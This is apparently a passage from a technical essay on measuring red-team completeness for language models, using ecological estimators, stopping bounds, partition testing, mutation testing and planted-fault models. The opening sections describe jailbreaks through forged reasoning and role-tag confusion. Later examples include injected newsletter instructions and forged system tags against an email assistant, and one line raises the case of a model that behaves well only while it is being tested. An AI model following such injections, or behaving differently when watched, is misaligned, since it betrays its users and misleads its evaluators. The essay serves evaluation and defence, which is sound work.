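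To measure it, they took neutral text from the web, wrapped identical copies in the tags of each role, and trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal activity. Because only the tags differed between copies, the classifier could learn only from their effects. They then applied it to an ordinary conversation about gardening. For passages of the model's reasoning, the classifier's average estimated probability that the text was reasoning was 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as the user's words.

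The attack experiments fit the theory. Across six OpenAI models, harmful requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time, while requests with fake reasoning succeeded about 60% of the time. Absurd reasons for complying worked nearly as well as plausible ones, as one would expect if the models did not examine them as outside claims. When Ye and colleagues removed the style of the fake reasoning but kept its argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

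Ye and colleagues also tested the theory's prediction about ordinary injections that imitate a command from the user. They put one fixed command into 212 templates that presented its source in different ways, and measured how strongly the model took the command for user text before it generated a response. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the least confusion to 70% in the group with the most.

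A red team could use these measurements to rank attacks before trying them, and the theory suggests looking for any sign of a text's source that an attacker can forge. The statistical estimates below give only the number of missing techniques, so they can't guide a search in this way. But the measurements require access to a model's internal activity, and Ye and colleagues made them on only four open models. They also don't show whether other kinds of attack work the same way, such as encoded requests, which need not imitate anyone.

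The leading closed models now mostly resist fake reasoning. Ye and colleagues think these models have learned to treat text that sounds like reasoning as suspect, but still do not identify its source correctly. If so, attackers should be able to find another disguise that works, and a red team can test this.

### Discovery curves

A discovery curve plots the number of distinct failures against the number of findings or the effort spent. It rises steeply while most findings are new and flattens as more of them repeat earlier ones. The count has to exclude repeats, which the Arena's count of successes includes.

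A flattening curve may still be far from its end. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) postulates that the number of recurring failure modes in one area of use grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of failures observed. At that rate, each doubling of the findings adds the same number of new modes. A red team that had seen 34 techniques after 100 findings and 40 after 200 would reach 46 after 400 and 52 after 800. The curve would keep flattening but never level off. The postulate still lacks its most direct test, which is to draw increasingly large samples of failures from one deployed system and count the modes in each.

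### Borrowing from ecology

Ecologists surveying a rainforest have a similar problem, because a sample of insects will include the common species and miss many rare ones. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) proposed treating software testing the same way. Each test input corresponds to a captured insect, and the behaviour it reveals, such as a bug or a path through the program, corresponds to the insect's species. Böhme's central hypothesis is that the rare species already found contain information about the undiscovered ones.

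Suppose the red team of the email assistant has 200 findings, which fall into 40 techniques. Twelve of the techniques appear once and six appear twice. If *n* is the number of findings and *f*₁ the number of techniques seen exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next finding uses a new technique is

*f*₁ / *n* = 12 / 200 = 6%

If the team removed one of its 200 findings at random, there would be a 12 in 200 chance that no other finding used the same technique. In that case, the technique would have been new if the finding had come last. Statisticians call the probability of drawing something unseen the missing mass.

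The Chao1 estimator also uses *f*₂, the number of techniques seen exactly twice, to estimate the total. With *S* for the number already found,

estimated total = *S* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂) = 40 + 144 / 12 = 52

The formula follows from an inequality. Let technique *i* appear λᵢ times on average in a sample of this size, with the actual number varying at random around that average. The expected numbers of techniques seen zero times, once and twice are then

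*f*₀ = Σ e^(−λᵢ), *f*₁ = Σ λᵢe^(−λᵢ), *f*₂ = Σ λᵢ²e^(−λᵢ) / 2

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives *f*₁² ≤ 2*f*₀*f*₂, so at least *f*₁² / (2*f*₂) techniques remain unseen. Chao1 therefore estimates a minimum, which is exact only if all the techniques are equally easy to find.

Together, the estimates suggest that at least 12 techniques are still missing and that the next finding has a 6% chance of containing one of them. If exactly 12 are missing and all are equally likely, each has a 0.5% chance of appearing in a given finding, and another 200 findings would reveal about seven or eight of them (12 × (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) ≈ 7.6). Böhme recommends this kind of extrapolation for deciding whether more testing is worthwhile.

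The 6% is a chance per finding, not per attempt. If the team needed 10,000 attempts to get its 200 findings, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new technique is 12 in 10,000, or 0.12%. If one attack can use several techniques, as most attacks in the Arena did, the 6% instead means that the next finding is expected to reveal 0.06 new techniques, since one finding could reveal two.

With only 200 findings, the estimate is also uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee for Good-Turing that holds for any mixture of common and rare kinds. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error after *N* independent draws is no more than

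1/*N* + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / *N*)

For 200 findings and 95% confidence, this comes to 36 percentage points, so the true chance could be as high as 42%. The guarantee allows for the worst case, and typical errors are much smaller. Still, a team would need more than 10,000 findings to guarantee that the error is at most five points.

Red teams don't draw their attacks independently either. Böhme tested the estimators on AFL, a program that generates inputs automatically and builds on those that reached new behaviour, by running it on six programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates became more accurate as tests accumulated, even though AFL's inputs depended on earlier ones. This is encouraging for using the estimators with automated attackers, but a program like AFL runs far more tests than a red team has findings.

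### Deciding when to stop looking

A team that recalculates its estimate after every batch and stops as soon as the figure looks low will tend to stop during a lucky run. Li and colleagues developed a bound that remains valid however often the team checks it. It works like a bet in which a gambler starts with $1 and wagers that fewer than 1% of tests will reveal a new kind of failure. Each test that reveals no new kind increases the gambler's money by 1%, and each test that does reduces it by 99%. If the true chance of a test revealing a new kind is 1% or more, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20.

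After about 300 tests in a row without a new kind of failure, the gambler would have $20, and the team could stop testing with 95% confidence. The actual procedure divides the money among bets of different sizes and starting times. It needs a somewhat longer run, but new failures at the beginning don't ruin every bet.

Li and colleagues tried the procedure on records of real coding-agent sessions. It gave tighter bounds than the Good-Turing method, with or without a correction for repeated checks. The bound applies to failures in a stated kind of use, so the tests must either resemble that use or differ from it in a known way. A developer can meet this requirement by replaying past user requests. But nobody knows how often real attackers will use each attack a red team invents.

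### How copies and rare techniques distort the estimates

Good-Turing and Chao1 depend heavily on how many techniques have been seen once or twice, so a few copies can change the result. Suppose contributors submit one slightly altered copy of six of the twelve techniques that had appeared once. The team now has 206 findings, with six techniques seen once and twelve seen twice. The Good-Turing estimate falls from 6% to 2.9%, and the Chao1 estimate falls from 52 to 41.5. The search appears almost complete, although the team has learned nothing about the missing techniques.

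Labelling errors can instead raise both estimates. If a labeller mistakes six findings from common techniques for six new techniques, the team appears to have found 46 techniques, 18 of them only once. The Good-Turing estimate rises to 9% and the Chao1 estimate to 73 techniques. Such errors are likely, since the human and the model that labelled attacks for PIAtlas often disagreed about individual techniques.

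An attacker that narrows its search also produces a low Good-Turing estimate. Nearly all the successful attacks on AgentDojo in Climbing the Hill claimed authority, so that attacker's next success would probably do the same. The estimate would be correct for that attacker, but a different one might quickly succeed in a new way.

Chao1 can miss almost all techniques that are very hard to find. Suppose there are 500 more techniques, each accounting for one finding in 100,000. A sample of 200 findings would contain about one of them. The Chao1 estimate would rise only from 52 to about 55, although the true total would be more than 550. Good-Turing is less affected, because the 500 techniques together account for only 0.5% of findings. But it treats every technique as equally important, and a rare one could be the only one that lets an attacker empty the mailbox.

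### Comparing two searches

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two searches. Biologists capture and mark some animals, release them, and later count how many of a second catch carry the mark. Suppose a crowd finds 40 techniques against the email assistant and a program finds 30, of which 12 are the same. The crowd found 12 of the program's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the techniques, there must be

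40 × 30 / 12 = 100

techniques in total. The two searches found 58 between them, so 42 would remain.

This assumes that the crowd was equally likely to find a technique whether or not the program had found it. Shared knowledge breaks this assumption. If there were 150 techniques, independent searches of this size would share eight on average. But if the crowd and the program began with the same published jailbreaks, they might share 12, and the estimate would still be 100.

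Differences in difficulty have the same effect even when the searches are independent. Suppose there are 30 easy techniques and 170 hard ones. The crowd finds 20 of each, while the program finds 16 easy and 14 hard ones. The expected overlap between the two sets of findings is 20 × 16 / 30 + 20 × 14 / 170, or about 12.3. The estimate is then about 97, less than half the true total of 200.

Specialisation can make the estimate too high instead. If people mostly found persuasive stories and the program mostly found strange formatting, the two searches might share only 12 techniques, when independent searches would have shared 15. The true total would then be 80. An overlap of 12 could therefore come from a total of 80, 100, 150 or 200 techniques, depending on how the searches are related.

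In *HoF-Bench* (2026), ten language models searched for 95 real software vulnerabilities. Because the total was known in advance, the results provide evidence that some were harder to find than others. The best single model, GPT‑5.6 luna, found 65 in four passes. Going from one pass to four added at most about 20 for any model, so GPT‑5.6 luna must have found at least about 45 in a single pass. If all 95 had been equally hard to find and the passes independent, it would have found about 88 in four passes. The forty runs in the main series, which covered all ten models, still missed 11.

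Using different searchers helped more than repeating the same one. One pass by each of the four leading models found 68 vulnerabilities on average, compared with 65 for four passes by the strongest. Twelve passes by three inexpensive models found 70 for $66, while the four passes by GPT‑5.6 luna cost $128. A red team using capture-recapture also has reason to choose a second search that differs from the first, because similar searches overlap too much and make the estimated total too low.

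### What a clean result shows

A team that has found no failures can still put an upper limit on the failure rate, though it can't use the number of techniques seen once or twice. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the example of 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in 520 independent prompts is (1 − *p*)⁵²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* = 0.57%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about one in 174.

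This is useful for common failures but not for rare ones. A model that fails on 1% of prompts would pass all 520 only 0.5% of the time, but one that fails on 0.1% would pass them all 59% of the time. Kaur also compares how much a clean result should shift the odds between two possible failure rates. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, it multiplies them by only 1.3.

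The calculation treats every prompt as a separate trial, but benchmarks often contain many versions of one template. For groups of *m* prompts whose results have correlation ρ, Kaur divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts give about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to roughly 1.1%. Kaur regards this as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

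The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur found that prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench were more than three times as similar to other benchmark prompts as to about 9,000 real user queries. Real attacks may be more like the benchmark prompts, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them that would settle this.

Software testers can also estimate a limit on the chance of a first failure after a clean record. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) treats a first error as a new species, meaning a kind of behavior not seen before, so its probability can't exceed the probability of finding any new species. Suppose the email assistant never leaks in 2,000 attempts, and the team records the sequence of tools it used each time. If only one sequence appeared exactly once, the estimated chance that the next attempt produces a new sequence is 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%, and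 the estimated chance of a first leak is no higher. If 100 sequences appeared exactly once, the limit rises to 5%, because the assistant is still doing things the team hasn't seen before. The estimate has no stated confidence level, and it requires every kind of leak to count as a new sequence.

### One campaign is one trial

In an adaptive campaign, an attacker uses each reply to choose the next attempt. If an expert sends the email assistant a hundred messages this way and all of them fail, Kaur counts one failed trial, not a hundred, because each message depends on those before it and one bad idea at the start can make the rest fail. To run a second trial, the team has to start again with another operator or random seed and no information from the first.

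The number of trials is then usually very small. Ten independent campaigns without a success show, with 95% confidence, only that the next campaign has less than a 26% chance of succeeding. A longer campaign is still more useful than a short one because the extra effort raises the elicitation rate, the probability that the procedure produces a failure from a given kind of model.

Kaur uses two such rates to measure what a clean campaign is worth. Let *q*₁ be the elicitation rate on unsafe models and *q*₀ the rate on acceptable ones. The discrimination of the procedure is

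κ = |log₂[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]|

in bits per trial. The fraction compares how often the procedure finds nothing in an unsafe model with how often it finds nothing in an acceptable one. When *q*₁ is higher than *q*₀, each bit from a clean result halves the odds that the model is unsafe. The last column of the table assumes that the model was initially as likely to be unsafe as acceptable.

| Elicitation rate, unsafe models (*q*₁) | Elicitation rate, acceptable models (*q*₀) | Discrimination | Chance the model is unsafe after one clean campaign |
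|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.93 bits | 34% |
| 90% | 85% | 0.58 bits | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 0 bits | 50% |

A procedure that breaks half of unsafe models can provide more evidence than one that breaks 90% of them, if the second also breaks nearly every acceptable model. If the second breaks 85% of acceptable models, for example, a success multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by only 90/85, or about 1.06. Such a success exposes a failure that the developer can fix, but it hardly helps to tell unsafe models from acceptable ones. Persistent attackers may well break nearly every acceptable model. The Arena's participants broke all 13 models, so unless all 13 were unsafe, a crowd of that size can also break acceptable ones.

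How much evidence a team needs depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. Suppose the model is initially as likely to be unsafe as acceptable, and releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one. Kaur's rule is to release the model only if the evidence reduces the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of at least 100. Three clean campaigns with rates of 90% and 10% are enough, since each reduces the odds by a factor of nine. With rates of 90% and 85%, the team would need twelve. A fixed set would need 9,204 independent prompts to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%.

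Kaur chose the rates in these examples to illustrate the formula. Developers almost never report such rates for their own procedures. A team can estimate *q*₁ by running its procedure on models known to be unsafe, such as planted-fault models. Estimating *q*₀ is harder because it requires models known to be acceptable. If the team knows only an upper bound on *q*₀, and that bound is below *q*₁, using the bound gives a cautious estimate of the discrimination.

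Even a careful measurement of *q*₁ may not apply to the model under test. A model that recognises a test and behaves well until it ends would be harder to catch than the known unsafe models, so finding no failures would be weaker evidence of safety than the formula suggests.

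## What software testing means by an adequate test

Statistical estimates of what a red team has missed depend on the failures it has already found. Software engineers often start instead by working out what defects a program could contain, then ask whether their tests would reveal them.

### From fault to failure

Engineers distinguish a defect from its effects. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a failure as an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of the error.

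Suppose a conventional mail program must never forward a message labelled "private", but its programmer forgot about capital letters, so the check misses the label "Private". The faulty check is dormant until someone tries to forward a message labelled "Private". The program then marks the message as safe to forward, which is an error, and sends it, which is a failure. If the network is down, the error causes no failure, and a tester who looks only at sent mail sees nothing wrong.

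An attack involves two faults. The attacker's input is an external fault, and it can do harm only if the system already has an internal fault, called a vulnerability, that lets it in. When the email assistant forwards a private message because of instructions in a newsletter, the newsletter is the external fault. The vulnerability is the model's tendency to follow instructions in mail, which remains even if the newsletter is blocked.

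A fault model explicitly describes the kinds of defect a system may contain, and testers use it to choose their tests. The textbook chapter *Test Case Selection and Adequacy* (2007) describes a company whose earlier products failed when an input was too long for the memory set aside for it. Its testers would therefore try oversized inputs on the next product. Testers of the mail program might try labels with capitals, extra spaces and spelling mistakes.

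A fault model based on the code can miss things the programmer left out. In another of the chapter's examples, a program should convert plain text, HTML and PDF files, but the programmer forgot about PDF. A tester looking for mistakes in the existing code would have no reason to try a PDF file, but one working from the specification, which lists all three formats, would try one and find the omission immediately.

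### What an adequacy criterion promises

A test adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding when a set of tests is good enough to stop testing. Ideally, passing an adequate set would prove the program correct, but showing that a set is adequate in this sense is as hard as proving the program correct directly. Practical criteria therefore only identify gaps in the tests. Each criterion produces a list of obligations, such as running each line of the program, and a set of tests satisfies it if every test passes and at least one test meets each obligation.

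Statement coverage, the share of a program's executable lines that the tests run, is the most familiar measure of this kind. The textbook chapter applies it to a real function that reduces repeated spaces to one. A single test with the input "doesn'tEvenHaveSpaces" runs every line, yet the function fails on an empty input. A stricter criterion, which requires the function's loop to run zero times, once and several times, would force a test of the empty input. But stricter criteria don't guarantee that tests will find a given fault either, so the chapter rejects comparing criteria by their guarantees.

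Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, measured how well coverage predicts how many faults a set of tests detects. They made 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs by drawing at random from the developers' tests, and counted how many artificial faults each set detected. Among sets with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and detection was only low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage predicted detection no better. They recommend using coverage to find parts of a program that need more testing, but not as a target for quality.

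Another study from the same year compared 250 Java projects and found a strong correlation, with no benefit from taking the number of tests into account. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) examined this conflict in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*. The two studies made different comparisons, one between projects and the other between sets of tests within a project. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues also consider it unrealistic to hold the number of tests fixed. Developers usually raise coverage by adding tests, and earlier research had found that large sets with low coverage and small sets with high coverage did not occur in practice.

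A test can't reveal a fault in code it never runs, so low coverage is a clear warning, but high coverage is much weaker evidence that the tests would find a fault. Coverage also becomes less informative once people treat it as a target. According to the textbook chapter, developers who must reach 80% coverage under time pressure will write the simplest tests that get them there. Similarly, a red team required to try all 34 techniques in PIAtlas could meet the requirement by writing one weak attack for each.

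### Dividing the inputs or sampling at random

Partition testing divides a program's possible inputs into groups, or cells, and tries at least one input from each. Random testing draws inputs from the whole range, ignoring the cells. The debate over these two methods is the closest precedent in software for comparing an undirected crowd with a red team that works from a taxonomy.

Partition testing seems intuitively better than random testing, because it uses knowledge of the program and tests every cell. But experts disagreed early on about random testing. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) recounts that one classic book of the late 1970s called it "probably the poorest" way to choose tests, while another recommended it for a program's final testing.

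In *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, Duran and Ntafos (1984) compared random and partition testing by simulation and concluded that random testing may often be more cost-effective. They divided each simulated program's inputs into 25 or 50 cells, and partition testing ran one test in each. A cell had a 2% chance of consisting almost entirely of failing inputs, and otherwise fewer than 5% of its inputs failed. On average, 32 random tests did as well as 25 partition tests, even though these conditions seem to favour partition testing. Random testing would therefore be cheaper whenever devising the cells raised the cost of a test by more than 28%.

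The reason lies in how the failing inputs are distributed. Let θ be the share of all inputs that fail and *n* the number of tests. If cell *i* has a failure rate of θᵢ and receives *n*ᵢ tests, the chances of finding at least one failure are

random testing: 1 − (1 − θ)^*n*

partition testing: 1 − Π_i (1 − θᵢ)^*n*ᵢ

If 1% of all inputs fail and the tester can run ten tests, random testing finds a failure with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If the tester instead puts one test in each of ten cells, that probability depends on where the failing inputs lie.

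| Where the failing inputs lie | Random testing | One test in each of ten cells |
|---|---|---|
| They make up exactly one cell | 9.6% | 100% |
| All in one of ten equal cells | 9.6% | 10% |
| Spread evenly over ten equal cells | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| All in a cell that holds 91% of inputs | 9.6% | 1.1% |

In the last case, the large cell gets only one test, which has a 1-in-91 chance of hitting a failing input. The other nine tests go to cells with no failing inputs.

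Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, proved that partition testing is never worse than random testing if all cells are the same size and receive the same number of tests. Later work summarised by Chen, Tse and Yu extended this result to cells of different sizes, provided that each receives tests in proportion to its size. When testers don't know where the failures are, proportional allocation is the only allocation guaranteed to do no worse than random testing.

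In the table's last case, proportional sampling would take 100 tests, with 91 in the large cell and one in each of the others. Both proportional sampling and random testing would find a failure 63.4% of the time. If the failing inputs instead made up one of the small cells, proportional sampling would always find a failure, while random testing would still find one 63.4% of the time. The gains are usually smaller in real programs. In an experiment with seeded errors, dividing the inputs into equal cells with one test each improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average.

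### When a taxonomy helps

Partition testing has a large advantage over random testing only when some cells contain far more failures than others. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) varied the simulations of Duran and Ntafos in many ways. Random testing remained at least 80% as effective as partition testing except when they made the cells with the most failures harder for random inputs to hit, which lowered it to 77%. Making the inputs within each cell behave more alike had little effect. They concluded that a few cells with unusually high failure rates are more useful than many uniform cells with ordinary ones.

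The same reasoning applies to taxonomies of attacks. Suppose the email assistant obeys any forged system tag but resists almost every other attack. If a taxonomy has a cell for forged tags, one test from that cell would reveal the problem. A taxonomy that sorts attacks by the subject of the private message, such as money, health or family, would spread forged tags across all its cells. Testing each cell would then find the problem no faster than random testing, however neatly the taxonomy divided the subjects.

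Hamlet and Taylor suggest choosing cells where testers suspect failures. They would focus on parts of a program that the least experienced programmer wrote, that changed late in the design, that have failed before, or that make a developer uneasy. For the email assistant, a red team could focus on a newly added calendar tool, a hastily patched defence and any technique that broke the previous version.

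A crowd differs from random testing, so these results don't show how well it would do. A random generator picks inputs without regard to which are likely to cause failures, and it takes little effort to run. The textbook chapter describes a program that breaks text into lines, on which testers could run a few million random inputs overnight if another program checked the results. Contributors to a competition are slower, and they choose attacks they expect to work. If they guess well, they are doing something like suspicion testing without a list. If they all copy one successful template, they may cover less ground than random testing would.

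Random testing can miss very small groups of failing inputs, even when tests are easy to run. The chapter's example is a program that solves the equation *ax*² + *bx* + *c* = 0 and divides by zero when *a* and *b* are both zero. Random values between −10 and 10 would almost never include this case, but a tester who tried a few special values such as zero would find it quickly. The chapter recommends trying the suspicious cases first and, if none fail, generating many random ones instead of inventing more cells. A red team could similarly work through a taxonomy before opening a competition.

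Finding failures and gaining confidence require different tests. Tests aimed at likely failures don't represent ordinary use, so passing them is weak evidence of how often the program will fail in practice. Once developers have fixed the faults found in a suspicious cell, testing it further may be no more informative than testing any other cell. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that if a program passes one test in each of 100 cells, one can be confident only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 25. Being 99% confident that the rate is below one in a million would take about 4.6 million successful tests drawn from ordinary use.

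Dividing the inputs can even increase the number of tests needed for the same confidence. A red team needs 299 independent attempts, all unsuccessful, to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of attempts would succeed. To have this confidence for each of the 34 techniques in PIAtlas separately, it needs 10,166 attempts. The separate results are more informative, because an overall rate can hide a technique that nearly always works, but few teams could make that many attempts on every model they test.

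### How mutation testing works

Mutation testing checks a set of tests by planting faults in a program. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every mutant. The rules for making the changes are called mutation operators. Typical operators replace a plus sign with a minus sign, reverse a condition or delete a statement. The tests kill a mutant if at least one of them fails on it, and otherwise the mutant survives.

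Suppose a mail program should block attachments larger than 10 megabytes, and its developer has written two tests, one with a 5-megabyte attachment and one with a 20-megabyte attachment.

| Change to the program | 5 MB test | 20 MB test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" becomes "smaller than" | Fails | Fails | Killed |
| The blocking step disappears | Passes | Fails | Killed |
| "Larger than" becomes "at least" | Passes | Passes | Survives |

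The mutation score is the share of non-equivalent mutants that the tests kill, here two out of three. The third mutant survives because no test uses an attachment of exactly 10 megabytes. Adding such a test raises the score to three out of three. Statement coverage would not have shown that this test was missing, because the original two tests already ran every line of the program.

An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original program, so no test can kill it. Inozemtseva and Holmes give the example of a loop that adds one to a counter and stops when the counter equals ten. If the condition becomes "at least ten", the loop still stops at the same point. No procedure can recognise every equivalent mutant, so someone has to inspect the surviving mutants or make an assumption about them. Inozemtseva and Holmes counted every mutant that the developers' full set of tests missed as equivalent.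 By this count, 0.4% to 35% of the mutants in their five programs were equivalent, and they acknowledge that the method tends to overestimate.

Two assumptions connect these small changes to real faults. The competent programmer hypothesis is that most faulty programs are close to correct, so a small edit can imitate many real mistakes. The coupling effect is that tests that detect simple faults tend to detect complicated ones too. If both hold, a set of tests that kills nearly all the mutants should also find most real faults.

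Some real faults don't resemble any standard mutant. *LLMorpheus* (Tip, Bell and Schäfer, 2025) describes a JavaScript library that gave wrong results for time zones with negative offsets because its developer had left out a call that removes the minus sign. A leading mutation tool for JavaScript could not reproduce this mistake because it alters only a few kinds of function call. Adding operators for every function a developer might forget or confuse would produce an overwhelming number of mutants, and the tests have to run on each one.

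### Whether mutants stand in for real faults

The evidence that mutants can stand in for real faults is mixed. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues describe two studies that used the same collection of real Java bugs. The first, led by René Just in 2014, covered 357 bugs and found a moderate to strong correlation between killing mutants and detecting the real bug. This correlation was stronger than the one between statement coverage and detection, and it remained significant after the researchers controlled for coverage.

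The second study, led by Mike Papadakis in 2018, covered 231 of the bugs and drew thousands of random sets of tests for each. It also found a moderate to strong correlation before accounting for the size of the sets, but the correlation was weak or negligible among sets of the same size. The team concluded that the number of tests explained much of the apparent connection.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues reject the idea that the number of tests simply distorts the comparison, for the same reason as in the dispute over coverage. For each of the 231 bugs, they built 100 test sets by adding tests until the mutation score stopped rising, and another 100 by doing the same for code coverage. The sets built using mutants were more likely to detect the real bug, but they were also much larger, so that comparison alone can't show whether mutants lead to better tests or only to more of them.

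A developer can use mutation testing without settling this question, because each surviving mutant that isn't equivalent suggests a specific missing test. The dispute matters more for interpreting the score. If one set of tests kills 90% of the mutants and another kills 80%, the first will probably find more real faults, but the 90% is not a reliable estimate of the share of real faults it would find.

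### Mutants written by language models

Language models can write mutants that fixed operators can't, including ones that target a particular concern. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, a system Meta used between October and December 2024 to strengthen its tests for privacy faults. ACH gives a language model a description of an earlier privacy bug and prompts it to introduce a similar one into another piece of code. It keeps the mutant only if the code still builds and passes all the existing tests. ACH then prompts the model to judge whether the mutant is equivalent to the original and, if it isn't, prompts it again to write a new test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant.

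From 10,795 pieces of code, ACH produced 9,095 mutants that built and passed the existing tests. It classified 4,660 of these as not equivalent to the original code, and they led to 571 new tests. Meta's engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed in two trials and judged 36% to be relevant to privacy. Of the 571 tests, 277 ran no new lines of code, so a tool that kept only tests that add line coverage would have discarded them. All the tests pass on Meta's current code, so they guard against future mistakes and don't reveal existing ones. Foster and colleagues don't report how many real faults the tests later caught.

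Examples of real bugs can make a model's mutants more realistic. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, built SMART, a system that searches 130,000 past bugs for ones resembling the code it is about to change. They also trained its models on mutants known to behave like real bugs. They evaluated SMART on 1,991 real Java bugs by its real-bug detection rate, which measures how often the tests that reveal a real bug also detect the mutants made for it. SMART's rate was 92.6%, compared with 57.9% and 32.0% for two earlier systems that also used language models.

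A mutant can pass this check and still behave quite differently from the bug. Wang and colleagues therefore also compare the set of tests that fail on the mutant with the set that fail on the real bug:

similarity = number of tests in both sets / √(size of first set × size of second set)

If a bug makes one test fail, and a mutant makes that test and three others fail, the similarity is 1/√4, or 0.5. SMART's average was 0.38, compared with 0.26 for the better of the two earlier systems. SMART's mutants resemble real bugs much more closely than the earlier systems' mutants do, but they are still far from copies.

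A model can also read the existing tests and look for what they miss. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, asked five language models to add a subtle bug to correct solutions to short programming exercises, one that the exercises' own tests would not catch. A much larger set of hidden tests then checked whether each change was a real fault. The table shows how many of the changed programs, called mutants, passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test.

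| Source of mutants | HumanEval exercises | MBPP exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Language models that see the tests | 87.7% | 79.1% |
| Language models that don't see the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| Tool with fixed rules | 4.4% | 5.7% |

These tests were easy to get past, since the two sets of exercises averaged only about eight and three visible tests. The gap is still large enough to show that a mutation score depends heavily on how the mutants are made. A developer could write tests that kill nearly every mutant a fixed set of rules produces, and a model that reads those tests might still produce a mutant they miss.

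### Which assumptions fail for a language model

These methods assume that a tester can tell correct behaviour from incorrect. A programmer can specify what the attachment filter should do at every size, but nobody can write a specification that covers every sentence an email assistant might produce. Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when a system follows a specification that describes the intended function badly. This can easily happen with a language model, for example when a rule against forwarding private messages doesn't cover summarising them for a stranger.

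Testers of ordinary software can sometimes avoid the problem by treating the previous version as correct and looking for differences in the new one. Fan, Gokkaya and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, point out that this preserves any mistakes the old version made. The method works even less well for an email assistant, because a new version can word every reply differently without making any of them worse.

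A second problem is that a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, which makes it harder to tell when a test has killed a mutant. Suppose the email assistant leaks on 1% of attempts and a copy with a planted defect leaks on 10%. The tester might count the copy as killed if it leaks at least once in ten attempts with the same newsletter. The defective copy would do so 65% of the time, but the original would also do so 9.6% of the time. The tester therefore has to compare failure rates over many attempts instead of relying on a single pass or fail.

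A language model's defects have no single location and may be spread across its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Statement coverage has no useful counterpart either, because in a model that uses every weight for every answer, the first message would bring coverage to 100%. The competent programmer hypothesis also fails, because nobody wrote the model's behaviour line by line and the model is not a small edit away from being correct. Without that hypothesis, there is little reason to expect that a test that detects a small change to the weights would also detect the defects left by training.

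Finally, an attacker deliberately chooses inputs that cause failures, while an ordinary program's failure rate depends on how often its users happen to enter them. If one email in ten million made the assistant forward private messages, the owner could easily run 4.6 million tests on ordinary mail without seeing a leak, and most customers would never see one. But an attacker who found that email could send it to every customer the same day.

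A red team should therefore give more tests to the cells where it suspects a weakness or where a failure would do the most harm, because the size of a cell hardly matters against an attacker. Proportional sampling would give nearly all the tests to ordinary mail, the largest cell, and hardly any to forged system tags, which almost never appear in real mailboxes. Hamlet and Taylor criticize partition testing, but they call it the only way to look for rare catastrophic failures.

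## Planting faults in models to test the red team

When a red team finds no faults, the model may be sound or the team may have missed something. To learn how often it misses faults, the team can practise on planted-fault models, AI models to which researchers have deliberately added a known defect. This adapts mutation testing, but scores the people or programs that write the attacks instead of a fixed set of tests.

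Suppose the owner of the email assistant wants to know whether a red team would notice if the assistant obeyed forged system tags. The owner can train one copy to obey them, prepare a second copy without the defect, and see whether the team can tell the two apart.

### Coverage and mutation in neural networks

Researchers first tried to carry coverage over to neural networks, which consist of many small units called neurons. Each neuron outputs a number. *DeepXplore* (2017) argued for a measure called neuron coverage:

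neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test / all neurons

The 10,000 images in a standard test set together covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks that read handwritten digits. This suggested that even a large set of tests could leave parts of a network unused.

Critics soon found that high coverage could be easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly every neuron, and adds that tests can still uncover misbehaviour in unusual cases after coverage reaches 100%. Researchers devised stricter measures. One, defined in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), divides the range of each neuron's outputs on the training data into *k* sections and counts how many the tests reach. If a neuron's outputs ran from 0 to 10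 in training and *k* is 10, tests that produce 0.5 and 7.2 cover two of its ten sections. But coverage remained a poor guide to how well a network withstands attack, according to *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

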